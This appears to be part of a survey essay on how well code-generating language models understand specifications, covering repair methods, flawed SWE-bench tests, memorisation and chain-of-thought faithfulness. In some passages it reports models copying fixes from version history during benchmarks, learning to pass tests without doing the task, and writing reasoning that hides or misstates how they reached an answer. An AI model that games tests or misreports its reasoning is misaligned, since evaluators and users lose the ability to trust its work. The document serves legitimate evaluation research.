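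A model may also pass the tests because it has memorized the solution. OpenAI had people write the HumanEval problems by hand to keep them out of the training data of code-writing models. But the problems have been public since 2021, and a model trained later may have seen their solutions. Such a model could solve problem 84 by retrieving a stored solution, like the lookup table in Section 1.

Despite these weaknesses, examples do catch misreadings. Xu and colleagues audited 120 runs of their method, each of which produced a pool of candidate programs. In each of 10 runs, all the programs shared the same misreading. Comparing them with one another would not have revealed it, but an example from the problem statement did.

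### Does better code show better understanding?

Tian and colleagues present the improvement in GPT-3.5's code as a sign that its understanding improved. The scores are good evidence that μFiX helped the models they tested, but weaker evidence that its check detects misunderstandings. Measuring how well the check detects them would require judging the explanations independently, then counting how many wrong ones it caught and how many right ones it rejected. Tian and colleagues report the final programs' scores instead.

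μFiX might raise scores only because it gives the model more attempts, since it uses about twelve times as many tokens as plain prompting. Tian and colleagues tested this by giving another method the same number of calls to the model, which it used to write more programs and choose among them by running tests. The extra programs raised the average score by a relative 3.65% over structured planning alone, while μFiX raised it by 11.45% even without the phase that summarises failed code. Extra attempts therefore don't explain the whole gain.

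These results don't show whether it matters which explanations μFiX corrects. Being told to reconsider might help a model even when its explanation was right, for example by making it work through the calculation in more detail. A useful control would be to trigger the same correction at random and see whether the scores fell.

In another experiment, DeepSeek-Coder still wrote the code, but GPT-3.5, which Tian and colleagues considered better at reasoning, refined the explanations instead. The average score on three versions of HumanEval rose by only 1.55% in relative terms. If DeepSeek-Coder's main difficulty had been understanding the problems, better explanations should have helped more. Either its own explanations were already adequate or it had trouble turning good ones into code.

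Tian and Chen's follow-up method, Specine, infers understanding from performance even more directly. It treats the correctness of the first program as an indicator of how the model perceived the specification. If the program fails any test, Specine has the model reconstruct a specification from the code, compare it with the original and add clarifications. On APPS, GPT-4o-mini solved 56.33% of the problems with Specine and 40.33% with μFiX.

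Some of Specine's tests come from the problem statement, and a language model writes the rest. About 60% to 73% of the model-written tests were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. If five such tests each had an independent 70% chance of being correct, all five would be correct 17% of the time, so Specine would often diagnose a misreading when the program was correct. Tian and Chen analysed 60 of Specine's failures by hand and attributed 23 to poor tests, 12 to inaccurate reconstructions of the specification, and 25 to badly chosen clarifications.

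One of their case studies shows why a higher score may not mean better understanding. Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote a program that passed none of the evaluation tests for a CodeContests problem. After Specine clarified the purpose of the task, a new program passed 77.56% of them, and clearer input requirements raised this to 80%. The score reached 100% only after Specine added hints, which can include recommended algorithms and data structures. Tian and Chen conclude that the model now fully perceived the specification, but it may already have understood what the program should do and needed the hints only to work out how to do it.

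μFiX's advantage has also shrunk on newer models. Xu and colleagues compared it with Self-repair, one of its original rivals, which has the model explain why its code failed a test and then fix the code. They used competition problems, because strong models already solve more than 90% of HumanEval with plain prompting.

| Model | Plain prompting | Self-repair | μFiX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.2% | 30.6% | 30.9% |
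| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.3% | 27.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.7% | 55.9% | 56.3% |

These are average scores over six evaluations. μFiX clearly beats plain prompting but leads Self-repair by at most one percentage point. In the original experiments with GPT-3.5 on APPS, μFiX scored 35.67% and Self-repair 23.00%. On the newer models, analysing the specification as μFiX does seems to add little to ordinary debugging.

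BeSpec tries to find the cause of a failure before changing anything. The model predicts properties that any correct program should have, such as printing only "yes" or "no", and BeSpec checks whether each program in a pool has them. If some programs don't, BeSpec checks whether the original problem requires the property. It then checks whether the specification was unclear or the code was faulty, and rewrites the specification only if it was unclear.

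Xu and colleagues also compared the specifications, before and after the changes, with the original problem statements, which is a more direct check of this process than a pass rate. In 120 audited runs, they found 55 improvements and 12 changes that introduced errors. This is evidence that the method can correct a written interpretation, although the model may still not follow that interpretation when it writes the code.

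## How often do test suites give the wrong verdict?

The tests in Section 5 judged short programs written from scratch. Coding agents now mostly change existing software, and the best-known benchmark for that work is SWE-bench. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) describes it as a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 widely used Python projects. Each task begins with an issue, a bug report or change request that the project's developers have already dealt with. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch, a change to the code that should solve the problem.

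Two sets of tests, both hidden from the model, are used to grade the patch. The first contains tests that failed on the old code, and the second contains tests that passed on it. A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets. Suppose an issue reports that a function that removes duplicates crashes on an empty list. The first set might call the function with an empty list, and the second might check that [1,2,3,2,4] still gives [1,2,3,4]. A patch that returns an empty list for every input would pass the first test and fail the second.

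The developers wrote most of these tests to check their own code. A wrong patch can pass if they didn't think to test for its error, and a correct patch can fail if it differs from theirs. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks for unfair tests and unclear descriptions, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. Both kinds of wrong verdict turned out to be common even in those 500.

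### Wrong patches that pass

One task asks for a change in how Django, a Python framework for building websites, passes a password to a database program. The new code must put the password in an environment variable, which can only contain text, so it must first convert a password stored as a number. The original test tries only the password "secret". *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found 25 patches that leave out the conversion and still pass.

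They looked for such gaps in two stages. First, a language model used the issue, the developers' patch and the original tests to write extra tests. It removed requirements that only the developers' patch would meet, and added tests for relevant lines of code that no test had run. Second, a model wrote deliberately wrong patches that passed the original tests. Three models voted on whether each one behaved differently from the developers' patch. If a wrong patch also passed the new tests, a model wrote another test to reject it. If a patch equivalent to the developers' failed, a model loosened the test responsible.

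Adding tests against the deliberately wrong patches exposed more gaps than covering untested lines did. The first version of the extra tests rejected at least one previously passing patch in 190 of the 500 tasks. Covering the untested lines raised the count to 198, and adding tests against the wrong patches raised it to 251.

Yu and colleagues applied the final tests to 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked systems, all of which had passed the original tests. Of these, 2,184 (19.78%) failed. The systems' scores fell by 14.56 percentage points on average. The leading system's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

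A manual inspection found that some of the new tests, in 53 tasks, wrongly required something specific to the developers' patch. Yu and colleagues corrected these tests before calculating these results. Excluding those 53 tasks, the number of rejected patches is 1,683, or about 15%, and the average fall is 11.22 points. Yu and colleagues describe 53 out of 500 as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, but Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that this is the share of tasks that had a bad test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject.

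Better evidence comes from 100 patches that only the stronger tests rejected. Two of the researchers examined them by hand and attributed 47 to logic errors, where the patch does something fundamentally wrong, and 35 to incomplete fixes, which handle the main case but miss special ones. The other 18 had faults such as the wrong data type or a mistake at the boundary of a range. The researchers assigned every patch to an error category, so they apparently found no correct ones.

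Yu and colleagues conclude that the remaining challenge for models is to understand what the code should do. Their categories don't establish this, because a logic error, like the failures in Section 5, may be only a coding mistake. A model that didn't convert the Django password may have understood the request but missed a rule about environment variables.

### Earlier estimates

Researchers knew about this problem before language models wrote patches. Wu and colleagues describe a 2015 study in which Zichao Qi and others re-examined patches from earlier automatic repair programs and found that some passed the tests but damaged the software. One set-up used the program being repaired to help determine whether its own tests had passed.

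For SWE-bench Verified, estimates have varied with the method. An audit called PatchDiff ran all the developers' tests, including those the benchmark leaves out, on 877 passing patches from three systems and found that 68, or about 8%, were wrong. A 2025 method called UTBoost used a language model to write additional tests. When Yu and colleagues ran these on their 11,041 patches, only 105, or about 1%, failed. UTBoost also revealed errors in the software that reads the test results. Correcting those errors changed the verdict on 79 patches without any new tests.

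Part of the uncertainty comes from unclear issues. PatchDiff also compared each patch with the developers' version on newly generated inputs, and 260 of the 877 behaved differently on at least one. When people inspected 77 of these, they judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51, sometimes because nobody could tell what the software was supposed to do on that input. In an older study, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, five to a patch, and all five agreed on only 118. So wrong patches can't be counted exactly until someone settles how to read the unclear issues.

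### Correct patches that fail

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published by OpenAI on February 23, 2026, examines the opposite error, in which tests reject correct patches. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws in the tests or the description, most of which caused this error. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other problems.

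OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. If none of those 82 can be solved from the description alone, a model that follows the descriptions can score at most 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%.

One flawed task asks for a change to a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs, so that it takes account of type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The developers' solution includes a new function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name. The task description never mentions this name, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check what it does. Another task comes from a fix for three separate problems in a mathematics library,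 and its tests cover all three although its description covers only one.

A model that fails such a task may have understood the request perfectly, because the tests require something the request leaves out, like the handling of repeated numbers in Section 1. A human contributor could ask, and OpenAI notes that the original issues were often part of long discussions between contributors and maintainers. Some gaps are fair, since a model can sometimes work out what a project expects from the surrounding code, but the code would not reveal the name of a function that doesn't exist yet.

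Developers can also depart from their own description. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (Chong, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a library for handling JSON data. The description of a new function says that it returns 0 if its input is not a JSON object, but the developers' code returns -1. Three older models all followed the description, although their code had other errors and would not compile. A test based on the developers' code would reject the 0 and accept the -1.

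### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that other companies switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged them not to, after an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks done with Claude's help. In one task, the project had implemented the operator "is not one of" as "is one of", and the tests repeated the mistake. They require the operator to return "false" for 3 and the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, so a correct implementation fails.

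OpenAI reached a similar conclusion in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then examined each one in detail, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, which gave a count of 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) dates the audit to July 2026, five months after the recommendation was made. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space where the hidden test requires two.

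Despite these flaws, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If every broken task rejected correct patches, a model that relied only on the descriptions could score no more than about 70%. Models must therefore pass some of the broken tasks, either because the tests are too weak or because a model may guess the unstated requirement or remember it from training.

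OpenAI may have undercounted the weak tests. The agents' review found them to be the main problem in 4.1% of the tasks, and the engineers' review in 9.4%. But the filter that chose tasks for review relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes leaves no such record. The February audit found many weak tests. One task is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and scores fell by 16.46 points on average. They chose only tasks that at least one system had apparently solved, so the fall across the whole benchmark would probably be smaller.

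### Why stricter tests are not always better

If the patches stay the same, adding a test can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass. Extra tests can therefore catch wrong patches that used to pass, but they may also reject correct ones, and they cannot correct the verdict on a correct patch that already failed. Removing or loosening tests has the opposite effect.

Lu, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error in October 2026 (*SWEPATCHTEST*). They had coding agents write test suites for 619 tasks from three benchmarks, then ran the suites on 82,579 patches. They counted a patch as correct if it had passed the benchmark's official tests, as about a third had. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected the largest share of wrong patches, 88.57% on average, but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones.

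The table compares them with suites written by two Claude models. The last two columns show a rough calculation of what a verdict would mean if half of all patches were correct and every test run gave a clear result.

| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Share of passing patches that are correct | Share of failing patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
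| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.57% | 50.20% | 81% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.91% | 66.76% | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.12% | 76.47% | 75% | 24% |

A pass from GPT-5.6-sol's suites is stronger evidence that a patch is correct than a pass from Opus 4.8's. But a failure is weaker evidence that the patch is wrong, since more than a third of the patches that fail GPT-5.6-sol's suites would be correct. Strictness alone doesn't explain these results, because Opus 5's suites reject almost as many wrong patches as GPT-5.6-sol's and accept many more correct ones. Both passes and failures from Opus 5's suites are therefore more reliable than those from GPT-5.6-sol's.

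Lu and colleagues measured how often a model's test suite made no errors, meaning that it failed on the original code, passed the developers' patch, and gave the right verdict on every other patch. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, achieved this on 9.21% of tasks. The standard is demanding because each task has 133 patches on average and one wrong verdict means failure. Lu and colleagues had also removed the tasks for which tests were easiest to write.

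Some of the apparent mistakes may not be mistakes, since the official tests decide which patches count as correct. Lu and colleagues tried to limit this problem by discarding tasks whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one solution, but it still arises in at least one of the remaining tasks. The issue in that task asks for the web server Caddy to accept several network addresses in one of its settings. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but the suite by GPT-5.6-sol doesn't, so it accepts a patch that the official tests reject. The suite also requires an error message when the setting is empty, so it rejects a patch that the official tests accept. The issue mentions neither the order nor the empty setting, so its text doesn't show which suite is right.

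### Solutions the model has already seen

Even a test suite that judges every patch correctly can mislead people about whether the model understood the issue. The SWE-bench projects and their developers' fixes are public, so a model may have memorised a solution in training, as with HumanEval in Section 5. Researchers call this contamination, and it lets a model pass without working out what the issue asks for.

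OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns, to try to draw out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash produced the new line of code and its exact position in the file. GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix for another task when given a fragment of the issue.

OpenAI also found signs that models rely on memorized fixes when solving tasks, which reciting a fix doesn't prove by itself. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description does not explicitly ask for. While working on the task, the model wrote that Django may have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A model can pass a task like this by remembering the developers' solution, but it will probably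 fail if it only follows the description, so the result depends more on memory than on understanding.

There is similar evidence from other benchmarks. Ganhotra cites a 2024 study in which models did much better on the HumanEval and MBPP problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least, although familiar problems may also be easier. Chong and colleagues attribute many of the three older models' successes on real projects to repeating code changes from their training data. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it added a note about evidence of memorisation to the model's SWE-Bench Pro score.

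A model can also find the solution during the test, even if the solution was not in its training data. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied the fix from the project's version history.

Wu and colleagues argue that evaluators should check for contamination and for weak tests separately, because the remedies differ. Stronger tests can't expose a model that has memorised a correct patch, since the patch will pass them too. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new tasks specially for benchmarks. Such tasks make memorisation less likely, but their tests may still be weak. AI developers often train models by rewarding them for passing tests, so a model may learn to pass the tests without doing what was requested, even on a task it has never seen.

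## Does questioning the model reveal what it has understood?

A model that passes every test by remembering the developers' patch may still fail a question about the issue. A user can also ask questions before any code exists. If the user asks what should happen to the list [2,2,2], a model with the drop-all reading should answer with an empty list, and one with the keep-one reading should answer [2].

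Such answers are evidence of stated understanding (see Section 1). They help predict whether the code will be right only if the model writes the code from the same reading of the specification.

### Questions about a diagram with one correct reading

Answers are easiest to mark when the specification has only one correct reading. Message sequence charts, which engineers use to specify how the parts of a system exchange messages, have only one because an international standard defines their meaning mathematically. Each part of the system has a vertical line, and each arrow between lines is a message. A part can receive a message only after another part has sent it, and events on the same line happen in order from top to bottom. If the order of two events doesn't follow from these rules, they can happen in either order, even if one is drawn much higher on the page.

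Mousavi (2026), in *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?*, tested three models on 43 tasks each. The tasks used nine charts from university lecture notes with known solutions. Some were high-level charts, which combine several simpler ones.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen 3.6 Plus | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the events | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 92% |
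| Say which events come first | 5 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| List the traces | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 58% |
| Composition | 5 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 48% |
| Draw a transition system | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Abstraction | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 20% |
| All tasks | 20 of 43 | 24 of 43 | 21 of 43 | 50% |

A trace is one complete order in which the events can happen. If two parts each do two things and exchange no messages, there are six traces. A transition system is a diagram of states and steps that allows the same traces as the chart. Composition combines charts, and abstraction removes a message or merges two parts without changing the order of the remaining events.

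Abstraction was the hardest. Suppose A sends a message to B, then B sends one to C, and then C sends one to D. After the message from B to C is removed, the new chart still has to show that B receives A's message before C sends its message to D, although no arrow or line connects these two events any more. The charts have a notation for this, but none of the models used it when they transformed a chart.

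Most earlier studies used downstream tasks, such as completing code or deciding whether two programs are equivalent. Mousavi cites one in which seven models judged equivalence correctly 59% of the time on average. A score like this doesn't show what the models got wrong, and Mousavi argues that questions about the order of events measure understanding more directly. In some wrong answers to these questions, the models sometimes ordered events on different lines by their height on the page, which is a recognisable misreading of the notation.

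The harder tasks test understanding less directly, because a model that knows the rules may still lose track of them while drawing a transition system, just as a model that understands a request may make a coding mistake. When the models succeeded at the harder reasoning, they often wrote and ran Python code that applied the rules. Mousavi also notes that some errors may come from misreading the pictures, and that the models may have seen copies of the lecture notes in training.

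### From recognising a formal specification to writing one

In *SpecEval*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) asked questions in the opposite direction. They gave Java programs to six models, all now long outdated, and tested whether the models could handle formal specifications of what the programs do. The benchmark has 204 programs and four tasks.

For the drop-all program, one correct statement is that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input. In the judgement task, the model decides whether such a statement is true of the program. In the selection task, it picks the strongest correct statement out of four. In the infilling task, it fills in a missing part of a statement, such as how often a number must occur. In the generation task, it writes all the statements itself.

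GPT-4, the best of the six models, judged 81% of statements correctly and selected the right one 90% of the time, but filled in only 41% of the gaps. When it wrote its own statements, 83% were correct, but they covered only 34% of the reference statements. Many of its statements were therefore true but too weak to describe everything the program does. Testing only whether GPT-4 could recognise a good specification would have overestimated its ability to write one.

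Even the 83% may be slightly too high, because Ma and colleagues counted a statement as correct if it held when they ran the program on its test cases, about 15 per program.

### Changing the form without changing the meaning

Ma and colleagues also rewrote each program in five ways that don't change its behaviour. They reversed a condition and swapped its two branches, reordered lines that don't affect each other, copied a variable and used the copy from then on, replaced all the names with random characters, or shuffled the existing names.

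Accuracy alone can hide the effect of such changes, because a model may get different programs right in each version. So for most tasks, Ma and colleagues took the programs that a model handled correctly in at least one of the two versions and calculated the share it handled correctly in only one. A model that judged statements by tossing a coin would score about 0.67. With random names, GPT-4 scored 0.14 on the judgement task and Magicoder, a small coding model, scored 0.52. Magicoder's accuracy on this task nevertheless rose from 44% to 60%, which suggests that many of its answers had little to do with what the programs did.

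Averaged over all tasks and changes, the effect ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4 to 0.57 for Llama 2. Random names had the largest effect on four of the six models. Names often indicate what a variable is for, so a model can answer many questions from the names without following the calculation.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example of the same problem. Gemma 3 27B misread a function called `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by its first number, rounds down, and adds its second number, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a number from 2 to 11. In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma gave the wrong range, such as 2 to 9. With the parameters renamed `a` and `b`, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30.

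If two wordings of a request have the same meaning, the same answer is correct for both. If a model's answers are incompatible, an examiner knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which. But a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Suppose a model that has understood a request gives matching answers to five rewordings 90% of the time, and a model that has misunderstood it does so 40% of the time. If the examiner starts out 50% confident that the model has understood, a changed answer lowers that to 14%, while matching answers raise it only to 69%.

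Models may also answer the same question differently each time, so an examiner has to repeat each version of a question before attributing different answers to the wording. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each prompt for this reason.

For requests in ordinary language, the main difficulty is finding rewordings that have the same meaning. "Remove every repeated number" suggests dropping all copies of a repeated number more strongly than "Remove the duplicates" does, so a model that answers the two differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning. And if the original request is ambiguous, a model that always keeps one copy will pass the test even if the user wanted all copies removed.

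The form of a question may also cause a wrong answer. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 answers that this is incorrect and then gives 5 + 8 = 13 as the correct answer. The model rejected most small sums phrased this way. It can evidently add 5 and 8, so an examiner who recorded only the "no" would wrongly conclude that it cannot.

### Potemkin understanding

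People who can explain a concept can usually use it, which is why teachers ask for definitions. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that asking for definitions works because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question can reveal the error. In a similar case in Section 2, one test was enough because the tester knew that the program was one of three.

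Mancoridis and colleagues call a small set of questions a keystone if any person who answers them all correctly must have understood the concept. A model may misunderstand the concept in ways that people don't, so it could answer the keystone questions correctly and still get other questions about the concept wrong. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Potemkin is said to have built.

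In one study, seven models from 2024 and early 2025 defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it then had to decide whether something was an example of the concept, write examples that met certain conditions, and edit texts so that they became or stopped being examples. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a verse that did not follow it, and then recognised that the words did not rhyme.

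The models failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 28% of the classification tasks wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. Mancoridis and colleagues report the classification rate as 0.55 because they double the share of wrong answers, so that guessing scores 1.

A second experiment tested whether the models agreed with themselves. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. On average, the models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o and less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. A contradiction means the model made a mistake somewhere, but the test can miss a mistake that the model makes both times.

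*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a LessWrong forum post, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, so a definition isn't a reliable keystone even for people. It also criticises Mancoridis and colleagues for not including a human baseline and for doubling their rates, though it wrongly halves the figures for writing and editing, which they had not doubled. Mancoridis and colleagues reply to a related concern by giving examples of mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. But without testing people on the same tasks, we can't tell how much larger the gap between defining a concept and applying it is in models.

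Writing and editing also require more than understanding. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but could not write one in correct metre. The classification errors are better evidence, although some of those tasks relied on experts' judgements of 40 posts from an online forum, and the right answers may be debatable. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that failing particular tasks shows a complete lack of understanding only if understanding is all or nothing.

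Newer research finds that the gap between stating something and applying it varies widely. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tested whether models could recognise what someone knows or believes and use that to predict or judge the person's behaviour. On one benchmark, a Llama model recognised the mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly answered only 27.5% of the questions that required applying it. On a second benchmark, the gap was at most 8.5 percentage points. On a third, a Qwen model did better on a task that required more than recognition than on recognition alone.

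*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) describes a test in which stronger models had to work out the rules of a physical world, rewrite them in a usable form, and make predictions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed three of five trials. In the other two, it stated the rules correctly at first but dropped or distorted one when it rewrote them. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly failed at other stages. Five trials per model are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a recent model can state rules correctly and then fail to keep to them.

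### Asking the model to restate the request

The simplest question a user can ask the model is what the request means. If the model answers that it will keep one copy of each number, a user who wanted every copy of a repeated number dropped can correct it at once. Section 8 discusses questions from the model to the user.

A restatement has to be specific to be useful. "I will remove the duplicates" fits both readings, but "[1,2,3,2,4] will become [1,2,3,4]" fits only one. If the user's request already contains this example, the model can copy the result, which is why μFiX hides the expected outputs (Section 5).

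A model may give a specific and correct restatement and still write code, such as the familiar keep-one line (Section 1), that follows another reading. The opposite can also happen. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their written reasoning and still reach the right answer without mentioning a correction. A wrong restatement is therefore good evidence of a misreading, but it doesn't prove that the code will be wrong.

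A user can test whether the code matches the model's stated reading by asking the model to predict the results for several lists and then running the program on them. If the model predicts [1,3,4] and the program returns [1,2,3,4], the model has not written the program it described. If the predictions match the program's results, that is evidence only for the lists tested.

Restating the request can also help even if it doesn't reveal how the model originally read it. Once the user confirms that repeated numbers should disappear completely, that requirement becomes part of the specification, and the model has clearer instructions.

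### Do explanations reflect what drives the answer?

The restatement is more trustworthy if models' accounts of themselves are generally faithful, meaning that they reflect what led to the answer. Researchers often test this by asking a model a question with and without a hint that suggests an answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether its explanation mentions the hint. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Anthropic, 2025) found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about one time in four.

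The reasoning can still look convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value leads to 4. Someone reading the written steps would have thought the model had calculated 0.8. A model might likewise take its reading of a request from an example or a function name, then present that reading as following from the description.

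Training can make models more open about hints. In examples from *CRoS* (2026), a model trained with the CRoS method mentions the hint, while one trained with another method does not. Both still abandon a correct answer for the wrong one in the hint. An honest account of how the model went wrong is useful to the user, but it doesn't correct the answer.

Planted hints are also an unusual situation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) reports a test with ordinary questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was as high as 13% for one model in commercial use, but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering, even though that model usually concealed hints. No single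 rate therefore describes how faithful a model is.

The difficulty of the task matters too. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, and that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Removing duplicates takes one familiar line of code, so a model may not need written reasoning to choose keep-one, and any reasoning it writes may have little influence on the choice. When the specification is long and unfamiliar, the reasoning is more likely to influence what the model does.

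*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) measures faithfulness by whether a model's explanations help to predict what it will do. 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, first without the explanation and then with it. The explanations reduced the number of wrong predictions by 11% to 37%. Explanations by other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger, which suggests that models have some knowledge of their own reasons.

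Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors got the next answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and explained that it would not take active measures when the numbers were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

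*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) is more sceptical. It argues that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. It also warns against judging faithfulness from a single run, because a model's responses can vary. Mayne and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a complete lack of self-knowledge, but they come from yes-or-no decisions about people and moral dilemmas, so they don't show how well a model's restatement predicts the code it will write.

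Researchers have also begun to train models to predict their own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues asked models whether a particular change to the prompt would change their answer, then made the change to check. Training on such questions improved the models' predictions, including on kinds of prompts not used in training. Training them to give explanations in their own words had mixed results. A specific prediction is easier to check than an explanation, and a user can ask for one about a specification, such as whether the program would be different if the request said "repeated numbers" instead of "duplicates".

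Future models may write down less of their reasoning. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model uses a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking of most reasoning models. When a model does less of its work in text, readers can learn less from that text about how it chose an interpretation of the specification. The user could still ask the model to restate the specification, then compare the behavior the restatement implies with what the code does.

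## Can comparing several programs and asking the user expose a misreading?

A user who asks the model what should happen to [2,2,2] already suspects that repeated numbers could cause a misunderstanding. Users often don't suspect this, and may ask only about inputs that give the same output under every reading. A computer can look for more useful inputs by running several programs that a model has written from the same request and comparing their outputs. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, they may follow different readings, and only the user can say which output is right.

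### How TiCoder chooses its questions

*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) turned this idea into a procedure called TiCoder. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues developed it further in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) and tried it with programmers. In their larger experiments, a language model wrote 100 programs for each request and, separately, 50 tests. Each test pairs an input with a proposed output, which may be wrong.

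TiCoder runs every program on every test and looks for a test that splits the programs evenly. It counts the programs that pass and the programs that fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller number by the larger. If 50 programs pass and 50 fail, the score is 1, and either answer from the user will eliminate half of them. If all 100 pass, the score is 0.

The user sees the test with the highest score and answers yes, no or undefined. After a yes, TiCoder discards every program that fails the test, and after a no, every program that passes it. "Undefined" means that the function isn't supposed to handle that input, so TiCoder discards nothing, which can waste a question. For one function that doesn't accept an empty list, the highest-scoring test used an empty list, because 8 programs passed it, 11 failed, and the score doesn't count the other 61, which crashed.

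TiCoder repeats this with the remaining programs until it reaches a set number of questions or runs out of tests. It then shows the user the programs that are left, starting with those that pass the most tests. The user can also keep the approved tests and rerun them whenever the code changes.

Lahiri illustrates the procedure with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The first test gives [2,3] as the output for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the user accepts it. The second gives [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and the user rejects it. TiCoder then discards the programs that keep repeated elements, and Lahiri concludes that the user wants a set, in which each element appears only once.

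| Reading | [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] | [1,2,2] and [2,2,3] |
|---|---|---|
| List each shared number once | [2,3] | [2] |
| Keep repeats that both lists contain | [2,3] | [2,2] |
| List only numbers that occur exactly once in each list | [2,3] | [] |

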